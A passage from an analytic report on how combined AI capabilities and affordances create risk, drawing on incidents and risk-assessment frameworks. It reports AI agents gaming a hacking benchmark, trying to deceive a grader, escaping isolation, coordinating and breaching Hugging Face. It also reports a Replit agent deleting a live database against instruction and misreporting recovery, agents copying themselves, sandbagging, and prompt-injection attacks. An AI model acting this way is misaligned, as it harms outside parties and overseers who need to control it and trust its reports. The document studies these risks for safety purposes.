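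The rule is also difficult to apply when an attack spans more than one session. In a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger asked whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. Suppose an agent reads a web page on Monday and saves a hidden instruction from it in its notes. On Tuesday, it reads those notes in a new session with private data and an outbound channel. Each session appears to have only two properties, but together they complete the attack. Matsuoka (2026) makes a similar point about shared memory in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, noting that deleting a malicious email does not remove what an agent has already stored. Developers could solve this by treating notes from an untrusted page as untrustworthy input, but their software would have to record where each note came from. Meta recommends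 such tracking for one of its other examples, an agent that writes code inside a company.

Many people also want agents that have all three properties and run in the background. Meta concedes that such uses fit the rule badly and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, safety depends partly on the person's attention. Meta hopes other AI systems will eventually do some of the checking, but those systems would have to be better at recognizing injected instructions than the agent they supervise.

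Filters still appear to have difficulty detecting prompt injections. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of Meta's filters on 8,400 emails. The emails came in pairs that differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed the authority to direct the agent. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the older filter scored 0.43 and the newer one 0.59. A filter that reads only the email is at a disadvantage because whether an instruction is acceptable depends on what the user has authorized. The test did not measure how often agents obey such emails, but it supports Meta's decision to restrict what an agent can do instead of relying on filters.

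Meta does not present the rule as sufficient. It lists risks that the rule does not cover, including agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges and the help an agent can give attackers who deliberately use it.

### An espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation.

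The agent contributed speed, knowledge of computer security, and the ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The group gave it tools by connecting it to ordinary security software. This is close to the combination of reasoning, knowledge and privileged access that Wisakanto and colleagues use as their example, except that the agent had to obtain the privileged access during the attack. People supplied the purpose and deceived the model by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defenses.

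Without the tools, Claude could still have given advice for members of the group to carry out. They could also have used their own knowledge of security instead of Claude's, since a state-sponsored group presumably has experts. So no single aspect of the AI system was clearly necessary for espionage against these targets. The combination most likely amplified an existing risk by letting a few people attack many organizations at once. The false story may have been more important, because Claude might have refused an openly criminal request, but Anthropic did not report a comparison of requests with and without the story.

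Claude's unreliability reduced the harm. The model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A more reliable model with the same knowledge and tools would have been more dangerous. CARMA's three effects do not cover this kind of risk reduction.

Anthropic could observe how the group used its model, but saw less of what happened at the targets. Outside security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details they needed to check it. The figure of 80 to 90% describes how the work was divided and does not measure how much less the group would have achieved without AI.

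### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret code, or "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments without internet access and intended them to work separately, but they shared one service, which supplied software packages.

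On 8 July, an agent with an apparently impossible task used this service to post a request for help, and other agents found it and replied. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

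The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but wrongly assumed that an automated grader would check how they got them. They looked for ways to deceive the grader and hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face. By then they had found a way onto the internet, where an agent discovered login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. About 700 agents joined the attack on the company, running their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag.

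OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report contain some evidence about what would have happened under other conditions. The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues at the research organizations METR and Redwood Research adds more.

| Condition | Evidence about its importance |
|---|---|
| Tasks that no model had ever solved | They made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those discussed on the board |
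| Large reasoning budgets | Agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the board |
| Reduced safeguards | In a later test with production safeguards, attacks on infrastructure fell by about 99% |
| A shared channel | Investigators judged that lone agents probably could not have reached several milestones |
| Exposed credentials | No comparison |

The figures for unsolved tasks imply a very strong association. There were 198 unsolved tasks and 700 others, so a task's relative chance of coming up on the board was:

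(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a task that some model had solved. Agents did not choose their own tasks, so this is better evidence than a comparison between agents that selected different work. But agents may have spent longer on the unsolved tasks, so the extra time, rather than impossibility, could explain part of the effect.

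OpenAI could separate the two because it has records of agents with solved and unsolved tasks and with small and large budgets. These records would provide the four results needed to calculate an interaction, but OpenAI reports the effect of each condition separately. If large budgets were dangerous only for agents with unsolved tasks, removing the broken tasks from the test might help as much as shortening every run.

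OpenAI's experiment with safeguards is the closest thing to a controlled test. After the incident, the company measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The software and standing instructions from its products reduced the rate more than a hundredfold, compared with the simpler instructions it uses to test research models. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, but they show that the dangerous behavior depended on how it deployed its models as well as on what they could do. Because both the software and the instructions changed, the result does not show which one mattered.

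It is harder to say how much the agents needed the message board. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials also found the first way to extract data from one of the company's servers, so a lone agent might have managed a smaller breach. In May, during training, a single agent had already used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. The board made the attack much larger because hundreds of agents could reuse a discovery within hours. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in.

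For one part of the agents' research, however, the board was necessary. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, and the grader starts only afterwards, so no agent could study the grader and then use what it had learned. With the board, an agent could leave behind a program that reported to the others after the agent's run had ended. Some agents near the end of their budgets did this, even though it might spoil their own results, and one of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. This is an unusually clear case of a new pathway, because the order of events shows that the board was necessary, without relying on an investigator's judgment.

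The board therefore both amplified the risk and opened a new pathway. The kind of risk also changed over the course of the incident, from cheating on a test, which gives the tester a false result, to breaking into another company, which harms people who had no part in the test.

Removing an affordance helped only briefly. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, and OpenAI unknowingly erased it on 6 July when it rebuilt the package service after an outage. The tests resumed the next day, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages. By 9 July they had also regained internet access. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to lower a scenario's likelihood given evidence that the system lacks a crucial prerequisite capability. An assessor who applied the same reasoning to access and recorded that these agents had no internet would have been wrong within days. In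 Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the internet was not among the agents' initial affordances, but it was within their reach.

OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments, which it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The explanation is plausible, but "rare" is doubtful. According to the company's own timeline, agents exchanged unauthorized messages from May onward, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using a message board, and decided they did not need to stop the test. Most of these factors were therefore visible before the attack on Hugging Face.

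Aspect interaction analysis would have covered only part of this incident, because it deals with one system at a time. An assessor studying a single agent could have predicted a message board by considering the agent's training in collaboration together with its ability to write to a shared service, and asking who else could read what it wrote. This would not have shown how hundreds of agents would divide the work, or that a message from one agent could overcome another's hesitation. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent had reasoned that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO".

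The independent investigation had important limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would examine and could remove confidential information from their report. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so they could not test how it behaved without the board. They had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and may have made them seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

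### The deleted database at Replit

The Replit incident of July 2025 happened without an attacker. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's coding agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the records.

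The agent programmed well enough for Lemkin to trust it with a real project, and it had permission to change the live database, but it failed to follow a clear instruction. In CARMA's terms, the harm required both competence and incompetence. An agent that could not write database commands could not have deleted the records, and Lemkin would have had little reason to give it the job.

Replit responded by starting to separate the databases that developers use for testing from those that hold live data. With that separation, the same mistaken command would have erased a test copy, and Lemkin would have lost perhaps an hour of work. Access to the live database, one of these aspects, therefore allowed a programming error to destroy real records. The agent's false statement about recovery could have made the loss worse, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

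The Rule of Two would not have prevented this. The agent could access and change a sensitive system, but it processed no untrusted text, so it had only properties B and C. Meta is right to exclude agents' mistakes from the rule's scope, because a rule designed to stop outsiders from taking control of an agent cannot stop the agent from making its own mistakes. A company that adopts the rule still needs limits on what an unsupervised agent can delete.

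Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's response to them. The agent said it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake without reliable information about its cause. The records show which command the agent ran and which permissions it had, but not why it ignored the instruction.

### The cases that nobody counts

All these incidents became known because something went wrong or a researcher showed that it could. Assessors also need to know how many systems have the same combination and cause no harm to find out how much the combination raises the risk. Suppose investigators examine 20 data leaks and find that 19 of the agents involved could access private data, read untrusted text and send data out. If 95% of all agents in use can do those three things, investigators would expect 19 out of 20 even if the combination had no effect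 on leaks.

Copilot gives a rough idea of the missing number. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. All of them were presumably using a product with the dangerous combination, yet there is no known theft through EchoLeak. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, because the attack gave the victim no visible sign of data leaving. Still, the three aspects were not enough by themselves. An attacker also had to find a way past the safeguards, and Aim Security may have found it first.

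The Hugging Face investigation has a similar gap. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably no more than about 6% of the total. Most of the others could reach the same shared service. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents that used the board because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for its messages. They can describe in detail how those agents behaved, but comparing them with agents that never found the board, or found it and left, would show more about which conditions mattered.

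Companies also decide which incidents to publish. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not cover whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, though there are signs that it may have been. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a Meta model had exploited a security flaw after Irregular, an outside testing company, accidentally gave it internet access. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Such logs would be more useful for studying interactions if they also included a sample of uneventful runs, with the same details about each agent's skills, permissions and tasks.

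When records are incomplete, analysts may combine steps from several incidents into one larger scenario. To avoid mistaking such a scenario for an observed event, Matsuoka proposes grading the evidence for each step separately, from speculation and laboratory demonstrations to confirmed real-world harm, and counting the whole sequence as observed only if a single case contains all of it. In his own scenario, a hidden instruction spreads to many agents and stays inactive until a later message triggers it, and the agents then use their permissions to destroy data and backups. Researchers have demonstrated the individual mechanisms, but as of 5 August 2026 Matsuoka had found no public record of the complete sequence. An assessor could reasonably enter the scenario in CARMA's log as a combination worth examining, but should not cite the EchoLeak and Hugging Face cases as proof that it has happened.

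## How working risk assessments treat combinations

Assessors have to anticipate how aspects will combine before a system is released. Few published assessments do this by examining pairs of aspects, as CARMA proposes. Some describe each threat as a combination of factors, others divide an attack into steps, and AI developers mostly test a system against thresholds for particular dangers.

### Environment, threat source and capability

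Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The framework describes every threat in three parts. The deployment environment is the setting the system works in, including its resources, permissions and oversight. The threat source is whatever drives the harm, such as a criminal or a system that pursues the wrong goal. The enabling capability is what the system must be able to do to cause the harm.

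Assessors use the three parts together to set "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. In the telephone fraud from the second section, for example, the environment is a phone connection that allows millions of calls, the threat source is the criminals who take control, and the enabling capability is persuasion. Unlike CARMA's four categories, the scheme includes the attacker, but it puts all of a system's skills and knowledge into one part, so an assessor could easily overlook an interaction between two capabilities, such as planning and deception.

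Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the scheme to seven risks. One is self-replication, in which an AI agent launches working copies of itself without human supervision. The environment was a group of servers running Kubernetes, a common program for starting and stopping software across many machines, and the agents had permission to use its commands. The threat source was a mismatch between the agent's goals and its operators', combined with unchecked autonomy. The enabling capabilities were coding, reasoning, mathematics, following instructions, general knowledge and acting as an agent. The lab lists the same capabilities for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, so the list does not help assessors identify which skills matter for self-replication.

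In the test, each agent had to keep an online service running under heavy load. The instructions did not mention copying, but starting a few more copies was a sensible solution. The researchers therefore also counted how often an agent "over-scaled", meaning that it started more copies than the task required. They combined the results in a safety score:

safety = 1 − R × (0.5 × O + 0.5 × N)

R is the share of runs in which the agent copied itself, O is the share in which it over-scaled, and N is the total number of copies, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two models copy themselves in every run and both have an N of 0.4. The one that never over-scales scores 0.8, and the one that always does scores 0.3. The formula therefore treats copying as much more dangerous when the agent also over-scales.

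General ability did not reliably predict the score. Larger models usually copied themselves more often than smaller ones from the same family, but mid-ability models from Alibaba's Qwen family had some of the worst scores, while the more capable Claude models never over-scaled. The lab's conclusions are inconsistent. Its summary puts most models in the green zone for self-replication, which permits routine deployment, but the chapter puts AI agents in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards.

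The researchers then changed the conditions for four models. They told the agents not to use or interfere with the servers' resources, and in a further test they also threatened to shut down any agent that failed at its task. The table shows how often the agents copied themselves in ten runs per condition.

| Model | Original task | With the prohibition | With the prohibition and the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
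| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Shanghai AI Lab concludes from o4-mini's results that an agent under pressure to survive is more willing to break rules. But o4-mini's rate of copying itself rose only from 20% to 30%, a difference of one run, and the threat did not change how often the other three models copied themselves. The researchers did not test the threat without the prohibition, so nobody can calculate the interaction between the two. There is much stronger evidence that the prohibition's effect depends on the model, since the prohibition completely stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from copying itself but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

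In the changed environment of the lab's updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an automated process now kept shutting down copies of a service that the agent had to keep available. The lasting solution was to start a separate service that the process would leave alone. The next table compares over-scaling in the two scenarios.

| Model | Heavy load (2025) | Repeated shutdowns (2026) |
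|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Two models that always over-scaled in the first scenario never did in the second, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from the lowest rate in the table to the highest. An assessor who chose a model for its good behavior under heavy load could have picked one of the worst for an environment with repeated shutdowns. This is good evidence that the risk depends on the model and its environment together.

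The comparison is imperfect because the task changed along with the environment, and starting extra copies is a more reasonable response when something keeps deleting them. The label "self-replication" is also too strong for the commercial models, because the lab defines it as copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as well as its software. The agents reached models such as Claude over the internet, so their copies presumably contained only the surrounding software. This chapter of the 2026 report also used the models from 2025, although other chapters cover newer ones, such as GPT-5.2.

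The 2026 report also has a clearer example of a new risk pathway, in which researchers let agents write and reuse their own tools and download code from the internet. None of the agents took the unsafe actions in the test before this change, but afterwards they reused unsafe tools in 24 to 56% of sensitive tasks and fell for malicious code in 82 to 95% of cases. When the researchers reminded agents to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, the rate for malicious code dropped from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro but stayed at 89% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. An assessor who had tested the reminder only on Gemini would have greatly overestimated its value for other systems.

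Environment is hardest to assess for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add a fourth part to the scheme, societal resilience. They argue that developers should set lower capability triggers for open models because they cannot restrict access or monitor use after release. In effect, the assessor must assume that somebody will supply whatever tools and permissions a dangerous capability needs. But Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the misuse risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, which releases open-weight models and has an interest in where the triggers are set.

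### Breaking an attack into steps

The environment-source-capability scheme identifies what an attack needs, but it does not show how the parts combine into a probability. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to do this for cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes its method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues set out in 2025. Analysts choose a representative attack, divide it into steps and use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how a model with a given score on a cybersecurity benchmark would change each part of the estimate. The basic calculation is:

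expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

AI can increase all four factors. Multiplying them produces an interaction relative to the additive baseline, as in the telephone fraud, even if the analysts never looked for one.

Each step's percentage is a conditional probability, the chance that the step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. Just multiplying these percentages cannot capture an interaction within a step. For example, an AI agent trying to steal customer records may have security knowledge, access to the company's internal documents, or both.

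| The agent has | Enters the network | Finds the records | Sends them out unnoticed | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Security knowledge | 30% | 20% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Internal documents | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Both | 30% | 60% | 80% | 14.4% |

Security knowledge helps the agent enter the network, and the documents help it find the records. The documents also describe the company's monitoring system, but only an agent with security knowledge can use that description to avoid detection. Neither aspect alone improves the chance of success at this last step, but together they raise it from 30% to 80%.

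An analyst who studied each aspect separately and assumed that their effects were independent would calculate:

30% × 60% × 30% = 5.4%

The true figure is 14.4%. The additive baseline gives an expected risk of 1.8% + 1.8% − 0.6% = 3.0%, so the interaction is 11.4 percentage points. Multiplying the steps accounts for 2.4 of those points. To find the other 9, the analyst has to estimate how likely the last step is when the agent has both aspects.

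Whether this error matters depends on the decision. Both calculations show that taking away the documents would help, since this reduces the risk to 1.8%. But if the company has decided not to release an agent with more than a 10% chance of stealing its records, relying on the simpler calculation would lead it to wrongly approve this one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly argues that a risk model may be good enough for comparing remedies but not for enforcing a threshold.

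Analysts can also lose an interaction when they are unsure how capable a model is. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the next version of a model is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking. A strong model has an 80% chance at each step and a weak one has 20%, so the average for every step is 50%. If the analysts treat the steps as independent, they get:

50% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%

But the same model attempts all four steps, so the steps are not independent. A strong model completes the attack about 41% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the average is about 20.6%. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer. The chance of success at the first step is 50%. If that step succeeds, the model is probably strong, so the chance rises to 68% at the second step, then 76% at the third and 79% at the fourth. Assuming independence makes the attack look less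 than a third as likely as it is.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* states that most current risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified", because an AI model that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Accounting for such correlations takes more data. Five uncertain quantities have 10 possible correlations between pairs and ten have 45, and experts would have to guess most of them.

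Krystal Jackson and colleagues have proposed using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a table of conditional probabilities for each effect. The table for the last step of the data theft would have a separate entry for an agent with both knowledge and documents, so the analysts would have to estimate that probability. But the tables grow quickly as causes are added. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

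Ordinary Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops. An agent that uses its access to get more access, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach did, creates a loop, and a defender who responds to the attack adds another. Analysts can represent loops by repeating the same factors for each hour or day, but they then have even more numbers to estimate.

Jackson and Murray both co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, so its comparison of their two methods is not independent. It does acknowledge that nobody can check either method's predictions against a historical record, because the catastrophes they are meant to predict have not happened. Some of the expert estimates also come from language models playing experts. If those models all misjudge a combination in the same way, querying more of them will not reveal the error.

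### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats a model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances as sources of systemic risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an international standard for general risk management that defines a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination".

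The Code calls for developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modeling. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), the Code defines this as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a systemic risk from a model could materialize. Most realistic pathways involve several sources of risk. For example, a scenario in which a model breaks into a power company would have to cover both its hacking skills and its access to a network.

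The Code therefore addresses combinations through the scenarios a developer chooses to model. It does not require the developer to examine pairs of sources or justify leaving a combination out. It calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that experts disagree on what these are. Two developers assessing similar models could examine quite different combinations and both reasonably believe they had followed the Code.

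The Code also lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics of systemic risks. The phrase refers to how a harm develops, as when a cyberattack causes a power failure that closes hospitals. CARMA's assessors would examine such a sequence when tracing how harm spreads through society. A developer could describe the sequence in detail without asking which of the model's capabilities and affordances made the cyberattack possible.

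Governments elsewhere have also paid little attention to what AI systems are allowed to access. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information about 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for a group of controls that included limits on AI systems' permissions.

### Thresholds set one domain at a time

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier safety frameworks in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Google DeepMind and other companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 such frameworks and lists as a shared feature capability thresholds, the levels at which "specific AI capabilities" would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. Chin reports that the industry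 consensus covers three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behavior.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing domains could lead it to miss a combination of capabilities. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they require a plausible causal pathway from a capability area to severe harm, and tests that closely track the potential for that harm. Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and fairly persuasive, but below the threshold for both. It might still break into a company by persuading an employee to reveal a password and then exploiting a flaw that only employees can reach. If the developer tests hacking without a person to deceive, and persuasion without a network to attack, neither test will reveal this risk.

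But Wisakanto and colleagues' claim that such frameworks overlook interactions is too broad. A cyberattack requires planning, programming and tool use, so a test that has a model complete a whole attack measures those abilities together. Some thresholds also combine abilities explicitly. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, sets a warning level for models whose situational awareness and stealth could together undermine human control.

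Developers also examine how a capability combines with safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI compared its models with and without production safeguards, which is an even clearer example.

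The criticism is more convincing for interactions between domains. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A low score on a biology test is therefore reassuring only if the model did not recognize the test and hide its knowledge. A company that sets separate thresholds for biology and deception could judge both results acceptable, even though the deception result casts doubt on the biology result.

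Shanghai AI Lab tested how well models can control their scores by telling them what share of 200 general-knowledge questions to answer correctly. For targets below its normal score, DeepSeek-V3 missed by an average of 11 percentage points, while QwQ-32B missed by 56. Because the researchers asked for these scores, the experiment does not show how often a model would hide its abilities without being told to.

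Companies may also start looking for unexpected risks too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes one company's framework for having no procedure to identify new kinds of risk before a model's release. For example, a model that can read much longer documents may learn unfamiliar tasks from them, which could change its risk in domains the company already tracks. The framework requires expert red teaming only after a model passes a capability threshold, so a model that was dangerous because of several moderate abilities might never trigger it.

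Experts do not agree on which capabilities would make a loss of control likely, so *The Loss of Control Playbook* focuses instead on three things that people can already restrict: the deployment context, the system's affordances and its permissions. CARMA treats permissions as a kind of affordance, but the distinction is useful. For instance, an email tool is an affordance, and the right to send messages without approval is a permission. A company can keep the tool and remove the permission without needing a precise estimate of the agent's abilities. This makes the agent less useful, however, and a company that underestimates the agent's abilities may see no reason to accept that.

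### Many pairs or a few detailed models

Assessors using CARMA's method examine many combinations briefly, whereas those using quantitative step models examine a few scenarios in detail. A team with 90 hours, for example, could spend two hours on each of the 45 pairs of aspect groups or 30 hours on each of three attacks. Experts can describe how two aspects might interact and roughly estimate the probability in two hours, but they would have time in 30 hours to divide an attack into steps, look for data and check whether the steps are independent.

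The main argument for breadth is that a detailed model cannot include a combination nobody thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that scenarios covering only part of the possible harm will give too low a total, and that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. They can help a company choose between safeguards, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe needs an upper bound.

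The argument for examining each pair in depth is that a brief look can produce a plausible story with an almost arbitrary score. In the data theft example, two hours might be enough to notice that knowledge and documents are dangerous together, but not to discover that most of the interaction comes from avoiding detection. Without that detail, the company might spend money on keeping intruders out and leave the description of its monitoring system where the agent can read it.

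Some of the 22 experts whose workshop led to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that complex models are worthwhile when the data is so poor. An analyst who has to guess 40 conditional probabilities may produce a precise-looking answer that would change completely if a few of the guesses changed. A simple model with wide margins of error would represent the uncertainty more accurately and might support the same decision.

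Chin draws fairly simple pathways for six catastrophic risks, including geopolitical and environmental ones that developers' frameworks usually omit. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. Chin also classifies the risks in advance, describing weapons risks as linear and involving a single AI agent. This description makes weapons risks easier to analyze, but an assessor who accepts it may not ask what several agents could do together.

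The choice between checking many combinations and modelling a few in detail depends mainly on whether experts already know the most dangerous ones. If they do, the time it takes to go through dozens of pairs would be better spent measuring the known ones. Otherwise, the detailed models may cover the wrong scenarios. There is little evidence about which method works better, because nobody appears to have compared the two on the same system.

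A team can also use the two methods in sequence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* presents CARMA's framework as a foundation for both step models and Bayesian networks. A team could spend 45 of its 90 hours on the pairs, at one hour each, and the other 45 on a detailed model of the most worrying pair.

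## How many combinations there are and how many matter

The 45 pairs in the last example are pairs of broad aspect groups. Assessors who work with individual aspects have a much longer list, and it grows quickly when they combine three or more at a time.

### Counting pairs, triples and larger sets

The PRA for AI taxonomy contains 43 source aspects: 32 capabilities, five fields of domain knowledge and six affordances. These aspects fall into seven of the taxonomy's ten groups, and the other three groups are impact domains. Ignoring order, the 43 aspects form 903 pairs (43 × 42 / 2) and 12,341 triples (43 × 42 × 41 / 6).

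| Combination | Among 7 source groups | Among 43 source aspects | Hours for the aspects, at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 21 | 903 | 226 |
| Triples | 35 | 12,341 | 3,085 |
| Sets of four | 35 | 123,410 | 30,853 |

The 15 minutes is an assumption, probably optimistic. Even at that rate, one person working 40 hours a week would need almost six weeks for the pairs, a year and a half for the triples and 15 years for the sets of four.

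Assessing the 21 pairs of groups is much faster and would take only about five hours. But each pair of groups covers about 37 pairs of aspects on average, and another 116 pairs have both aspects in the same group, so assessors never score them as pairs. The problem is worse for triples. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example in which reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access combine. The triple of groups it belongs to covers 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 triples of aspects, so an assessor who spent 15 minutes on that triple of groups would have less than four seconds for each triple of aspects.

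The list of combinations is shorter for a system that already has some aspects at their highest plausible level, because assessors cannot raise those further. If only ten aspects could still increase, there would be 45 pairs and 120 triples, which would take about 41 hours to assess.

### Nine levels instead of two

In these counts, each aspect is either present or absent, but the workbook's scales for capabilities and domain knowledge have nine levels. If every aspect had nine levels, each pair would have 81 possible combinations of levels and each triple would have 729.

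| | Present or absent | Nine levels |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of all pairs | 3,612 | 73,143 |
| Settings of all triples | 98,728 | 8,996,589 |
| Complete descriptions of a system | 8.8 trillion | about 10^41 |

At 15 minutes each, the nine-level settings of the triples would take one person more than 1,000 years.

Assessors can avoid most of this work. Bottleneck analysis uses only two levels of each aspect, the current one and the highest plausible one, so each pair has four settings. One is the current system, and assessors have already studied the two in which only one aspect is raised. Only the setting with both raised is new, so 903 pairs require 903 new scenarios.

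This shortcut fails if a risk is greatest at a middle level. For example, an agent may be just reliable enough that a company stops checking its work, but still make expensive mistakes. The company would supervise a weaker agent more closely, and a stronger one would make fewer mistakes. An assessor who considers only the current level and the maximum could miss the most dangerous version.

### How many conditions trigger a software failure

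Most of the 12,341 triples are probably harmless, and the practical problem is finding the exceptions. Software testers have a similar problem. A device with 20 inputs and ten values for each has 10^20 combinations, too many to test. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo therefore looked at how many conditions a failure usually needs in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions. NASA (2012) gives the example of a failure that occurred when an altitude setting was zero and a flow rate was below 2.2 liters per minute.

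Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. The table shows some of those earlier results.

| Software | Share of failures that pairs would reveal | Most conditions any failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 97% | 4 |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache server | More than 70% | 6 |
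| Spacecraft planning software, errors in finding correct plans | More than 80% | Not studied |
| Spacecraft planning software, engine and interface errors | About half | Not studied |

In all the software for which Kuhn and colleagues had data on what triggered failures, no failure needed a combination of more than six conditions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this pattern the "interaction rule", in which one or two conditions cause most failures and larger combinations cause progressively fewer. NIST's *Our Research Program* says the limit of six has held in thousands of failure reports.

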